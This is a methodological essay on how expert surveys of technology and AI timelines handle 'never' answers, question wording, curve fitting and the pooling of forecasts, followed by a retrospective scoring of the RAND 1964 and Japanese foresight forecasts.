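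The other is the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, which should have shown a large effect because its fixed-probability form had no "never" option. The median chance of "never" was 10% for researchers and 25% for the public. On the same exponential curve, ignoring those chances would bring the 50% date closer by 15% for researchers and 37% for the public. Dreksler and colleagues found no such difference. Their results for far dates fit the explanation better. The median researcher asked for the 90% year gave 2100, while the median researcher asked for the chance by 2100 gave only 70%.

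Some respondents may also misread the fixed-year form. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance in the first ten years, another 20% in the next ten and another 30% in the twenty after that. The correct answers for 10, 20 and 40 years are 10%, 30% and 60%. A respondent who thinks the question is about separate periods will write 10%, 20% and 30%, and the analyst will conclude that they doubt the machine will exist within 40 years.

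Some respondents probably read the question as asking about separate periods. In the 2023 survey, 196 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible if each figure includes the earlier years. Seven of them also gave fixed-year answers that added up to 100%, as if they had been dividing 100 points among periods. AI Impacts removed the impossible answers, but a respondent who misread the form and gave rising figures would have stayed in the data. But misreading cannot explain the 2019 answers of the 22 people. Even if their median answers of 1%, 4% and 10% referred to separate periods, they would add up to only 15%.

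Missing answers could have a small effect in the same direction. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question in the 2023 survey answered it. The lowest response rate was 90.3%, for the fixed-probability question about automating the job of AI researcher. If the people who skipped that question could not think of a year because they doubted the job would ever be automated, the remaining dates would be too early. This is speculation about roughly a tenth of the people who saw the question, and people skip questions for many reasons.

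### The years on the form

Respondents may also treat the years in the question as a hint about when the surveyor expects the event. With periods of 10, 20 and 40 years, someone with no firm view might save the high probabilities for the last one. The periods in AI Impacts' question about every task are partly an accident: they end at 40 years and those in its other questions at 50, because of a mistake in an early survey that later ones kept for consistency. (Grace and colleagues give the 2016 periods as 10, 25 and 50 years, but both later papers report 40 as the last one for this question.)

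Dreksler and colleagues used very different dates: the present, 2034 and 2100. This may be one reason why the answers to their two forms of the question agreed, since a respondent who sees 2100 can express confidence that the event will happen without placing it in the next few decades. But their survey also asked about a different event and had different respondents from the other surveys, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. A survey could test the idea by asking one random group about 10, 20 and 40 years and another about 10, 40 and 80, and comparing the answers for 40 years.

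The same problem affects the 13 of 18 AI milestones that had earlier dates in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey than in the 2016 survey. The 2016 survey asked for the chances within 10, 20 and 50 years, while the 2019 survey asked about 1, 5 and 10 years. These closer years could have produced earlier dates without any change of opinion. Among people who answered the unchanged fixed-probability form in both surveys, the milestone dates moved significantly later (p = 0.04). The stricter definition of a milestone in 2019 could explain that delay, so the delay doesn't prove that the new years caused the earlier dates in the main sample. Still, the surveys give weaker evidence of growing optimism than the count of 13 out of 18 suggests.

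### Every task and every occupation

The largest gap in these surveys is between two questions that seem to describe almost the same achievement. In 2016, most respondents forecast when machines could outdo human workers at every task, and a smaller group forecast when machines could do so in every occupation. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years for tasks and within 122 years for occupations.

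These dates should be close together because jobs consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task that workers do, no occupation should still need a person. Those tasks include deciding what to do next and coordinating with colleagues, as a surgeon must. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the two questions logically equivalent. Grace and colleagues call them "logically similar", which allows for some difference between the dates, but hardly one of 77 years.

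The gap has persisted, according to the figures in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

| Survey | Every task, 10% year | Every occupation, 10% year | Every task, 50% year | Every occupation, 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap between the 50% dates for tasks and occupations grew from 77 years in 2016 to 104 in 2022, then fell to 69 in 2023. But the wait for occupations kept growing relative to the wait for tasks, from 2.7 times as long in 2016 to 3.7 times in 2022 and 3.9 times in 2023. The ratios for the 10% dates are similar, between about 2 and 4.

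AI Impacts assigned each question to a random part of its sample, so sceptics could not choose the question about occupations. The groups were small in 2016, with 259 answers about tasks and 97 about occupations, but grew to 1,714 and 774 in 2023. The gap appears three times in the same direction, so it is very unlikely to be due to who received which question. It also appears within regions. In 2016, researchers with first degrees from Asia gave waits of 30 years for tasks and 104 for occupations, while those with first degrees from North America gave 74 and 169.

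The assignment shows that the questions caused the gap, but not which of the several differences between them did. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations began by dating the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then named an existing job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and finally dated the automation of all jobs. AI Impacts says it does not know what accounts for the gap, and lists these differences among the possible reasons.

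The missing assumption about disruption can explain only part of the 77-year gap. On an exponential curve with a median of 45 years, the 50% date would move to 122 years only if respondents saw about a 41% chance that a disaster ends progress for good. That would also lengthen the wait for the 10% date by about three quarters, but in 2016 that wait more than doubled, from 9 years to 20. Temporary setbacks could also add some delay, but hardly 77 years.

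AI Impacts also suggests that respondents may have thought about adoption when they read "occupation", even though both questions told them to consider only feasibility. The dates for single jobs do not fit this explanation well, although it is plausible because people usually hear about automation as something that happens to workers. In 2016, researchers expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027 and work in retail by 2031, which leaves little time for companies to replace their vehicles and staff. They gave one of the longest forecasts for the job of AI researcher, between 80 and 124 years depending on the region, although AI laboratories would surely be among the first employers to use a machine that could do it.

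If machines can do every task in 45 years, they can also do AI research in 45 years. Yet the people asked about occupations predicted that machines would need 80 years or more to do this one job. Most of the gap between the task and occupation forecasts therefore appeared before they reached the question about all occupations, so it can't come mainly from having to imagine thousands of jobs at once.

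The answers from Asia contain a contradiction. The predicted wait was 109 years for the job of AI researcher but 104 for all occupations, which include that job. If the same people had answered both questions consistently, the averaged curves could not have put all occupations first. The group was small, so a few inconsistent or missing answers could have caused the contradiction.

A third suggestion is that respondents picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. The jobs respondents expected to be automated last give some evidence against this. In 2023, computer and mathematical jobs were the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. If doubts about robots' dexterity had caused the late dates, respondents should have named more plumbers and electricians.

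This leaves the intermediate steps as the most promising explanation. To name the last job that machines will take, respondents have to think of the hardest work people do for a living, and they then have it in mind when they date the automation of all jobs. The question about tasks doesn't prompt them to do this. The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this account. In the fixed-probability group, the average wait (leaving out the most extreme answers) fell by 12 years for all tasks, 32 for the last job and 38 for all occupations. The date for all occupations seems to follow the date for the hardest one, though the estimates for both are very uncertain.

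A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle why experts give later dates for the automation of all occupations than for the automation of all tasks. One group would date the automation of all occupations without first answering about any single job. Another would name the hardest task before dating the automation of all tasks. If the first group's dates moved much earlier and the second group's moved much later, the intermediate steps would be the main cause. If neither moved, the word "occupation" itself would be the likelier cause.

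The gap suggests that preliminary questions can affect the dates people give in other technology surveys too. Someone who has just listed the obstacles to household robots, such as stairs, pets and insurance, may give a much later date for widespread use than someone who hasn't. The later date isn't necessarily worse, since the obstacles are real. But dates from a survey that asks about obstacles first aren't comparable with dates from one that doesn't.

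### Adding a time limit, a cause or an example

Another experiment in the 2023 survey is relevant to the difference between "never" and "not by then". AI Impacts asked one group for the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and asked another group the same question with "within the next 100 years" added. The first question has no time limit, so its answers should be higher if respondents see a substantial chance of a catastrophe after that period.

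The two groups gave almost the same answers. The median was 5% in both, and the mean was 16.2% among the 1,321 people with no time limit and 14.4% among the 655 with one. Chance could explain the difference in means. Respondents may believe that nearly all of the danger lies in the next century, or they may have expressed a general level of concern without paying much attention to the time limit. The experiment can't show which. If they paid little attention to the limit, a survey that replaces "never" with "not within 100 years" may get the same percentage even though the claim is different.

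A third group of 661 people estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI. This is one way the first group's event could happen, so it cannot be more likely than that event. Yet the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%, both higher than for the broader question. The difference between the means is nearly three times its standard error, and the smaller 2022 survey found a difference in the same direction. Describing how an event might happen seems to have made it look more likely here, whereas thinking about particular jobs seems to have made automation look further away. Extra detail can therefore shift answers in either direction, perhaps depending on whether it brings to mind a route to the event or an obstacle.

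Examples on the form can have much larger effects when probabilities are small. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the risk that AI poses to human existence. Those who first saw example odds for unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower. Researchers with more training in mathematics may be less swayed, but examples printed beside a question about a small chance of "never" are still likely to influence their answers.

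### Asking for the earliest date first

Survey designers also have to choose which year to ask for first. Rowe and Wright warn that people who begin with the 50% year keep the other years too close to it, which is a reason to start with the 10% or 90% year instead. But if people stay too close to whichever year they give first, starting with the 10% year could make their 50% and 90% years earlier, and starting with the 90% year could make their other two years later.

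The surveys above offer only indirect evidence on whether the order of the questions affects the answers. The fixed-year answers that Zhang and colleagues collected in 2019 started at 1% and reached only 10% after 40 years, as one would expect if a very low first answer held down the rest. But the researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues also started at 1%, for the present day, and their median was 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, so a low first answer evidently doesn't always keep the later ones low. To measure the effect of order, a surveyor would have to ask two random groups about the same probability levels in opposite orders.

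The ambiguity of the word "earliest" makes the choice harder. If one respondent takes it to mean a 1% year and another the expected date of the first sale, any influence of the first answer on later ones will differ between them, and analysts could not correct for it. A question about the 10% year at least gives everyone the same starting point.

### The three-part format

None of these experiments randomly assigned respondents to either a single question about a technology's arrival or separate questions about first use, widespread use and "never". Dreksler and colleagues come closest, because they asked for the probability of "never" as well as dates. But they asked respondents to both forms for that probability, so their results can't show whether asking for it changes the dates.

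Three claims about the format therefore rest on inference: that separate questions about first and widespread use reduce disagreement caused by different readings of "arrival", that a question about "never" leads people to give unconditional dates, and that the benefits outweigh any new distortion. The gap between tasks and occupations gives some reason to doubt the last claim. A respondent who has just estimated when the first household robot will appear might place widespread use too close to that date, or might think of everything that could go wrong in between and place it decades later.

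A direct test would need at least three groups: one asked for a single date, one asked about first use before widespread use, and one asked in the reverse order. It would also need a large sample, because researchers give such different dates. Judging by the spread of answers in Zhang and colleagues' survey, about 130 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the 43% they found between question forms. Detecting a 20% difference would take nearly 900 per group, or about 2,600 in all. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents, so an experiment of this size is possible, but almost all of the respondents would have to answer the same question in one of its three forms.

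## How "never" answers change the published date

An analyst has to decide how to treat people who answered "never". The same set of answers can give dates centuries apart, depending on whether the analyst leaves these people out, ranks them last or assigns them a year in the far future.

### Ten answers and five dates

Suppose ten experts predict when half of all homes will have a household robot. Seven answer 2030, 2032, 2035, 2038, 2040, 2045 and 2060, and the other three answer "never".

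| Treatment of "never" | Result | What the result tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, median | 2038 | The middle date among people who expect the event |
| Left out, mean | 2040 | The average date among people who expect the event |
| Ranked last, median | 2042.5 | The point by which half of the whole panel expects the event |
| Counted as 2100, mean | 2058 | Mostly the analyst's choice of 2100 |
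| Counted as 3000, mean | 2328 | Mostly the analyst's choice of 3000 |

2038 and 2040 are conditional dates, and a reader needs to know that three in ten experts rejected the condition. The 2042.5 figure ranks "never" after every date, as Gordon and Helmer did, and takes the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers. If two more experts changed their late dates to "never", half the panel would expect no robots and the median would no longer be a date.

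When a survey is repeated, leaving out the "never" answers can make the published date move later even though the panel has become more confident that the robots will come. Suppose two of the three sceptics change their minds and now answer 2080. The conditional median moves from 2038 to 2040, and the conditional mean moves from 2040 to 2049. If instead the person who said 2060 switches to "never", the conditional mean moves earlier, to about 2037. With "never" ranked last, the median is 2042.5 in both cases.

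A single late date can shift a mean considerably, even when "never" answers are excluded. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, the mean 50% date was 2081, compared with a median of 2040. With about 160 dated answers, changing one from 2040 to 5000, the last year on offer, would have raised the mean by about 18 years. A "never" answer, though more pessimistic, would not have affected the mean, because the survey left such answers out of its averages.

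### A median that left out half of the answers

In 2017, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy asked people when they expected a series of changes that AI might bring. Its *AI & Machine Learning Disruption Timeline Survey Results* gives the mean, median and standard deviation for each question, from 140 responses. The median answer for when computers will use most of the energy in the United States is 2030, and 40 people answered "later/never".

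The slides don't explain how the median treats those 40 people, but we can infer it from another question. When asked when AI would raise the median American income by 15%, 71 of 140 people answered "later/never". Because that is more than half, the median would have been "later/never" if the analysts had ranked those answers after every date. They reported 2030, so they must have left those answers out, and presumably did the same for the other questions.

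If all 140 people answered the energy question, 100 of them gave a date. With the "never" answers ranked last, the median falls just after the 70th date. In a normal distribution, the 70th percentile is about half a standard deviation above the median. The reported standard deviation is 8 years, so the median moves about four years, to 2034. If only 120 people answered, it moves to about 2035. Both figures are rough because the dates can't have followed a normal distribution very closely. The slides' 95% range for this question starts in 2015, before the survey took place.

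Three of the questions have the same published median, with very different numbers of doubters behind it:

| Event | Published median | "Later/never" answers | Median with those ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles cover half of highway miles | 2030 | 5 | 2030 |
| Computers use most US energy | 2030 | 40 | about 2034 |
| AI raises US median income by 15% | 2030 | 71 | "later/never" |

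The slides also rank some of the events, apparently by their average dates. They describe machines performing most surgery as "believed to happen last/never", with an average date of 2036. The average date for the income rise is 2031, which would put it near the middle of the list, although at least half of the respondents gave it no date. The closing slide describes the income effects as "believed to be negative". If that conclusion is based on the 71 answers, it is unjustified, because someone who expected incomes to rise by 10% would also have had to choose "later/never".

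### The World Economic Forum's tipping points

The World Economic Forum ran a more widely reported survey in March 2015. It received 816 responses from executives and experts in information technology about 21 "tipping points". For each one, respondents could choose a range from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or answer "never". According to the Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), the headline dates are means of the ranges, weighted by how many people chose each range and excluding the "never" answers.

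An appendix gives the share of "never" answers for every item, which ranges from 1% to 30.5%. In it, the analysts also explain that they considered giving "never" an arbitrary value, such as 50, but rejected this as "less methodologically sound". They were right, but a weighted mean also requires an arbitrary value for "20+ years".

Three of the tipping points share the headline date of 2026:

| Tipping point | Headline date | Expected by 2025 | "Never" |
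|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 2026 | 78.2% | 1% |
| First city of over 50,000 people with no traffic lights | 2026 | 63.7% | 5.7% |
| First AI machine on a corporate board | 2026 | 45.2% | 30.5% |

If both percentages cover all respondents, 45.2% expected the AI board member by 2025 and 69.5% gave a date, so 65% of those who gave a date expected it by 2025. The median among people who gave a date is therefore 2025 or earlier, but the median falls after 2025 when "never" answers are included and ranked last. If the analysts had counted "never" as 50 years, the headline date for the AI board member would have moved to about 2038, while the date for driverless cars would have stayed at 2026.

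The headline dates also mix two kinds of event. Eight of the 21 items are about a first, such as the first transplant of a 3D-printed liver, and the other 13 set a threshold, such as 5% of consumer products being 3D-printed. In its press release, the World Economic Forum (2015) described all 21 as the points at which technologies become "mainstream", although the first liver transplant might remain the only one.

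The business magazine Strategic Finance then mixed up two separate figures when it reported that, "according to 82% of the respondents", the first implantable mobile phone would arrive in 2023. The 82% were those who expected the phone by 2025, while 2023 was the average date among people who hadn't answered "never". The share who expected it by 2023 was probably lower than 82% and can't have been higher. The article mentioned the "never" option but didn't report how many respondents chose it, even though nearly a third did so for an AI board member.

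### From three points to a curve

Surveys that ask for probabilities need more processing, because each person supplies several points and the two question forms supply different ones. Grace and colleagues set out the method that AI Impacts has used since its 2016 survey:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.
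2. A computer fits a gamma distribution to the three points. This is a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, and the scale stretches the curve over a longer or shorter time. The computer looks for the pair that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the curve and the points as small as possible.
3. For each future year, the analysts average the heights of all the respondents' curves.
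4. The published 50% date is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%.

Every gamma curve rises towards 100%, so the method assumes that each respondent expects the event eventually. The person in the earlier example sees a 20% chance of "never" and otherwise expects a median wait of 15 years. On a fixed-year form, this person would give about 30% for 10 years, 48% for 20 and 67% for 40. The best-fitting gamma curve passes within about one percentage point of all three answers and reaches 50% after 22 years, compared with the true figure of 21. But it gives a 92% chance within a century, while this person's probability never exceeds 80%.

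With stronger doubts, the method also produces a headline date where none exists. Someone who puts a 60% chance on "never" and has the same conditional median would answer about 15%, 24% and 34%. Their probability levels off at 40%, so they have no 50% date, but the fitted curve reaches 50% after 80 to 90 years.

Zhang and colleagues, who also used gamma curves, warned readers to keep this forced rise to 100% in mind when interpreting the far end of the curves. They suggested that it partly explained why their combined curve was steeper than one drawn by LOESS, a smoothing method that fits a line to all the answers without assuming a particular shape. This is plausible, but their curve was also steeper than an average of the individual gamma curves. The forced rise can't easily explain that difference, because both results started from gamma curves, so the difference must come mainly from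 how the team combined the curves.

### What happens to a typed "never"

The fixed-probability form that AI Impacts used in 2023 asked for a number of years, but some respondents typed "never" or "infinity". According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the analysts replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years and found that their choice of value had little effect on the results.

That check offers limited reassurance. If the person with a 20% chance of "never" received this form, they would answer 3 years for 10%, 21 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. A gamma curve can pass through the first two points exactly, and it then reaches 90% after a little more than 70 years. By year 100,000,000 it is at practically 100%, ten percentage points above the 90% it is supposed to match, and the error would be the same at year 1,000,000. The results are insensitive to the number in this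 case because the fitted curve doesn't reflect the "never" that the number stands for. The replacement works better for someone who types "never" at both 50% and 90%, because the best-fitting curve then stays low for thousands of years.

Very few people seem to have typed "never" in the 2023 survey. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of that survey, gives the averages of the raw answers. For machines that can do every task, the 90% date has a median of 50 years and a mean of 457,000 years. About 860 people received this form, so four entries of 100,000,000 would produce a mean of that size. Those four would be 0.5% of the group, whereas 16.5% ticked Müller and Bostrom's "never" box at the same probability level. The two surveys were a decade apart and had different respondents and definitions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that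 many people who would tick a box will not type the word. Respondents to *Forecasting Transformative AI* had even less choice. They had to answer each question before they could continue, so anyone who doubted that the event would happen had to give some answer or quit the survey.

Adamczewski tested the curve-fitting and found that, in the worst cases, the curve matched two of a respondent's three points but missed the third badly. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't match all three. One person put the chance at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of it not happening by then from one in ten to one in 5,000. Squared gaps allow this because they treat an error of ten percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 90%. When Adamczewski replaced them with log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily,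 the extreme misfits disappeared.

He also tried other families of curves, including one that passes through all three points exactly. None of these changes moved the combined dates much, which is good evidence that the 50% date doesn't depend on the particular formula. But it isn't much evidence about "never" answers, because the standard families he tried, such as the Weibull distribution, also rise to 100%. Testing that assumption would require curves that can level off below 100% and a survey that asks respondents how high theirs should go.

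Grace and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals by resampling their respondents 10,000 times and repeating the averaging each time. The intervals therefore show how much the result depends on who happened to answer. They don't show whether the fitted curves end too high, because if every curve does, all 10,000 averages do too.

### Averaging probabilities or taking the middle date

How the individual curves were combined did matter in Adamczewski's reanalysis. An analyst can fix a year and combine everyone's probabilities (vertically), or fix a probability and combine everyone's years (horizontally). A horizontal mean is useless because a single entry of 100,000,000 years dominates it. The median gives the same curve in either direction. This leaves two practical options, the mean of the probabilities and the median.

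If three people in ten give the event no chance at all, the mean probability can never rise above 70%, but the median can approach 100% if the other seven are confident enough. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey about AI systems with subjective experience, researchers gave "never" a mean probability of 29% and a median of 10%. If each person's curve levelled off at 100% minus their probability of "never", the mean curve would stop at 71% and the median curve at 90%. An analyst using the median could then publish a date by which the event is 80% likely, while one using the mean would have to report that there is no such date.

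The curves that Dreksler and colleagues actually fitted to the researchers' dates already show the two methods diverging:

| Year | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 2034 | 31.0% | 20.0% |
| 2040 | 40.5% | 33.0% |
| 2050 | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 2060 | 56.8% | 58.7% |

The mean and the median give almost the same 50% date but differ at most other points. For 2070, the mean for researchers and the public together is 62% and the median is 70%. Publishing only the 50% date can therefore make a survey's results look robust to the pooling method even when its early and late dates are not.

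Adamczewski found the same pattern in the AI Impacts data, most clearly for the automation of every occupation. In the fitted curves for 2080 and 2100, respondents form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The mean of the probabilities reaches 20% in 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because the doubters keep it low. He prefers to combine the questions about tasks and occupations and take the median, which gives 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, though he rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". A planner who saw only these three dates wouldn't know that many experts consider the automation of every job unlikely even by 2100.

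Zhang and colleagues had planned to average the probabilities but switched to a median method, citing evidence that it produces more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. Averaging also tends to pull a group's probabilities towards the middle. But their method has a weakness. It takes the median shape and the median scale separately, so the resulting curve may not match any respondent's. For example, three respondents with shapes of 1, 2 and 3 and scales of 60, 10 and 20 years have 50% dates about 42, 17 and 53 years away. The median of those dates is 42 years away, but a curve with the median shape of 2 and the median scale of 20 years reaches 50% after about 34 years.

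Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives extreme views more weight. It pools forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into about 1%, while the ordinary mean is about 5%. But if even one respondent gives 0%, as a firm "never" implies, the pooled forecast is also 0%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method on the AI Impacts data because too many of the curves were at practically 0% or 100%.

The mean of the probabilities is better for a decision-maker who wants to give each expert's view equal weight, because every expert's doubts affect it. The median is better for describing what a typical expert thinks. Experts are so divided about occupations that neither is an adequate summary without the spread of answers. Adamczewski recommends showing the middle half of the individual curves, which on his combined measure runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048.

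### Three figures in one sentence

A survey can avoid most of these problems by publishing the share of "never" answers, the conditional date and the unconditional date together. For the ten invented answers, the report would read: "Three of the ten experts answered 'never'. The median date among the other seven was 2038, and half of the whole panel expected the robots by about 2043." If more than half had answered "never", the report should give the last figure as "no date" rather than leave it blank, because the lack of a date is a result.

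If respondents gave percentages for "never", the analyst should report the mean and median of those percentages and state whether the dates assume that the event happens. If they do, the analyst can fit a curve to each person's dates and multiply it by one minus the probability that person gave to "never". The analyst should also count "later than the last year on the form", "don't know" and blank answers separately. The MIT survey's "later" answers can't be counted this way because the survey combined "later" and "never" into one answer.

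Adamczewski's work suggests an objection to publishing several figures. He looked at 20 academic works that cite the 2023 AI Impacts survey and found seven that reported at least one of its two main dates. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both. He concluded that readers will spread a single headline figure whatever the authors intend, so it is better to give them a combined one. But combining can't solve the problem for "never" answers, because a single year can't express both a date and the chance that the event never happens. The never share is easy to miss when it is 30 pages away from the headline, as in the Forum's appendix. If it is in the same sentence as the date, a journalist at least has to leave it out deliberately.

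Publishing the anonymous answers is a further safeguard. Adamczewski could try other curves and pooling methods because he had every respondent's figures, and he released his code and the data so that others could do the same. For the MIT survey, readers have only the published summaries and must estimate the missing median from a standard deviation.

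## How past forecasts of first and widespread use turned out

Published answers let other people check a survey's calculations, but they have to wait to see whether its forecasts were right. Enough time has passed to judge some early surveys, including the RAND panels of 1963 and 1964 and the first Japanese survey, which covered the years from 1971 to 2000. Ambiguous wording makes this difficult, because the people judging the forecasts interpret it differently, just as the respondents did.

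### What anyone can score

A forecast of "never" can be proved wrong but not right. If an expert said in 1964 that nobody would ever station troops on the Moon, a garrison there next year would refute the forecast, but another century without one would not confirm it. A scorecard that counts only settled forecasts is therefore biased against "never". If an expert answers "never" for 100 inventions and five of them appear within fifty years, the scorecard will contain five "never" forecasts, all wrong, although the expert may be right about the other 95. It is fairer to count all 100 and score what "never" implies about a particular year, such as "not by 2014".

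The date of a first use can be hard to establish because few people may notice the event. Japan's sixth survey asked when scientists would clone livestock from ordinary body cells. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that the experts answered 2015, just before researchers announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Dolly was already seven months old by then, so scientists had probably already done what the experts expected to take almost two more decades. Public product launches can also be overlooked. Electrolux put a robot vacuum cleaner for homes on sale in 2001, but many people think the Roomba, launched a year later, was the first.

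Fixed-year probabilities are the easiest to score. They are usually judged by the Brier score, which for a single event is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. In January 1964, the median member of Gordon and Helmer's war-prevention panel saw a 10% chance of another major war within ten years. There was no such war, so the forecast scores (0.10 − 0)², or 0.01. If there had been one, it would have scored (0.10 − 1)², or 0.81.

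Even this example depends on the definition of "major war", because the Vietnam War could count as one. Gordon and Helmer seem to have meant something bigger, since they used the same panel's figures for the chance of a "third world war".

One good score doesn't show that 10% was the right figure, because a forecast of 0% would have scored a perfect 0. But over many events with a true chance of 10%, a forecaster who says 10% will average 0.09, which is better than the 0.10 averaged by one who always says 0%.

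The most common result of a technology survey is a 50% year, the year by which an event is given a 50% chance of happening. A single 50% year gives almost no information when scored this way, because it scores 0.25 whether or not the event has happened by then. Analysts have to check whether about half of the events happened on time across many such forecasts. A 90% year is more informative, because it scores 0.81 if the event has not happened by then.

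To score a forecast of widespread use, the analyst also needs a threshold and a measure of use, both fixed in advance. For example, the US Census Bureau estimated that about 10% of firms used artificial intelligence (AI) in late 2025 based on its old question, but about 18% in November based on a broader one. If an expert had given a 70% chance that at least 15% of US firms would use AI by the end of that year, the forecast would get a poor score of 0.49 on the old question, because the event didn't happen, but 0.09 on the broader one, because it did.

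By July 2026 the share on the broader question had risen from 18% to 22%, a sign of adoption because the question stayed the same. Most of the difference between 10% and 18% must come from the wording.

### What became of the RAND forecasts

RAND has looked back at its own 1964 study. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) counts artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translation among the many predictions that came true. All three exist, but the article doesn't compare the predicted dates with the actual ones, and that comparison changes how accurate the forecasts look.

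The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, three years before the panels started work. The science panel's 50% year for "effective fertility control" by the pill or some other simple and cheap means was 1970, so its members must have had more than first use in mind. The study also forecast that implanting artificial organs would be "common practice" in 1984. Surgeons implanted the first permanent artificial heart in December 1982, and the operation was still experimental two years later. The study's forecast for 1984 also included automatic translating machines. The US Air Force had used one translation program, Systran, since 1970, but most people had no such tool until free translation appeared on the web in the late 1990s. Whether the translation forecast was early, late or right therefore depends on whose use counts.

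The outcomes of some other items are easier to date:

| Item | Panel's median 50% year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global system of communication satellites | 1968 | Intelsat's satellites covered the globe in 1969 |
| Feasibility of correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | French doctors reported success against an inherited immune disease in 2000 |
| Controlled thermonuclear (fusion) power | 1986 | No fusion power station yet |
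| Machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | None by 2000; the first plausible candidates are AI models of the 2020s |
| Feasibility of limited weather control | 1990 | Nobody can change a region's weather substantially at an acceptable cost |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | Vaccines still work against particular diseases |
| Widespread, socially accepted use of personality drugs | 1983 | Depends on the meaning of "widespread" |
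| Military force on the Moon | Never | None so far |

The satellites were close to a scheduled project. Gordon and Helmer noted that the space panel agreed closely about the next fifteen years, and they attributed this to the space programme's firm timetable. The gene forecast is more impressive because nobody had a timetable for it. It also shows why the panel's final wording asked about feasibility and "not necessarily acceptance". Gene therapy is still a rare treatment a quarter of a century after the French results, so a forecast of widespread use by 2000 would have failed.

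The items in the table aren't a random sample, and even a careful forecaster should get some things wrong. About twenty of the science panel's items had a 50% year no later than 2000. The panels' wait until the 90% year was typically 1.8 times the wait until the 50% year, which puts the 90% years for fusion, weather control and general immunisation at roughly 2004, 2011 and 2018. If the panel's confidence had been justified, about two of the twenty items should have missed their 90% years. These three all missed, and so did the reconciliation of quantum theory with relativity, which the panel expected sooner than any of them. Four misses where about two were expected is mild evidence of overconfidence, in line with the disagreement among the panellists.

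In space travel, the panel was much better at predicting the first event than what would follow. People landed on the Moon in 1969. The panel also forecast a permanent lunar base by 1984, and people on Mars and mining on the Moon by 2000. Nobody has landed on the Moon since December 1972. The engineering forecast may have been sound, since a government that had kept spending at the rate of the 1960s might have built the base. But the panel evidently expected one step to lead to the next, and gave too little weight to the chance that the government would stop funding the work.

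The forecast for personality drugs is harder to judge. The tranquilliser Valium was one of the most prescribed drugs in America throughout the 1970s, so one judge could say that the panel's date of 1983 was right, or even too late. Another could object that Valium calms people without changing their personality, or that a drug most adults have never taken isn't in widespread use. Statistics can't settle the disagreement because the item contains no threshold.

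A numerical threshold can make a forecast easier to judge. The item on ocean farming required farms in the sea to produce at least 20% of the world's food, and the study's picture of 2000 included such farming on a large scale. Sea farms produce far less than that by any reasonable measure, so the forecast failed. A threshold was less helpful in another item, which had automation displacing 25% of the existing workforce from offices and services. Computers took over a great deal of office work, but many of the workers moved to other tasks, and it is unclear from the item's wording whether they count as displaced.

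*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* argues that people should judge a forecast by how well it lets them tell genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty, not by how uncertain it is. In 1964, there was genuine uncertainty about whether fusion would work, but the uncertainty about what "widespread" meant was avoidable. It remains sixty years later because people judging the forecast now can't ask the panel what it meant.

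The "never" answers have held up so far. The space panel's median was "never" for both a military force on the Moon and a fleet of warships in orbit around the Sun, and neither exists. These were fairly safe forecasts, though. The brain–computer link is a more interesting test, because at least a quarter of the science panel answered "never" while the median was 2020. By then surgeons had implanted electrodes that let paralysed people move a cursor by thinking. But the item required the link to extend a person's intelligence, which controlling a cursor hardly does, so this doesn't settle whether "never" was right.

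The study also forecast use of birth control indirectly, through population. The panel expected birth control to be available, so birth rates would depend on how widely people accepted it. The median forecasts were 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the true figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. The panel's forecast of 8 billion for 2100 was, in Bauman's words, "off by about 80 years". Death rates and food supply also affected population, so these errors don't measure acceptance alone. They do show that experts can correctly predict a technology's availability and still be far off on an outcome that partly depends on its use.

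### Seventy per cent of Japan's topics

Japan has checked its own forecasts on a larger scale than anyone else. For its ninth survey, in 2009, twelve expert panels judged the topics from its first five surveys, published between 1971 and 1992. Those five surveys contained 4,320 topics in total, many of them repeats. Yokoo reports that around 70% had been realised in full or in part.

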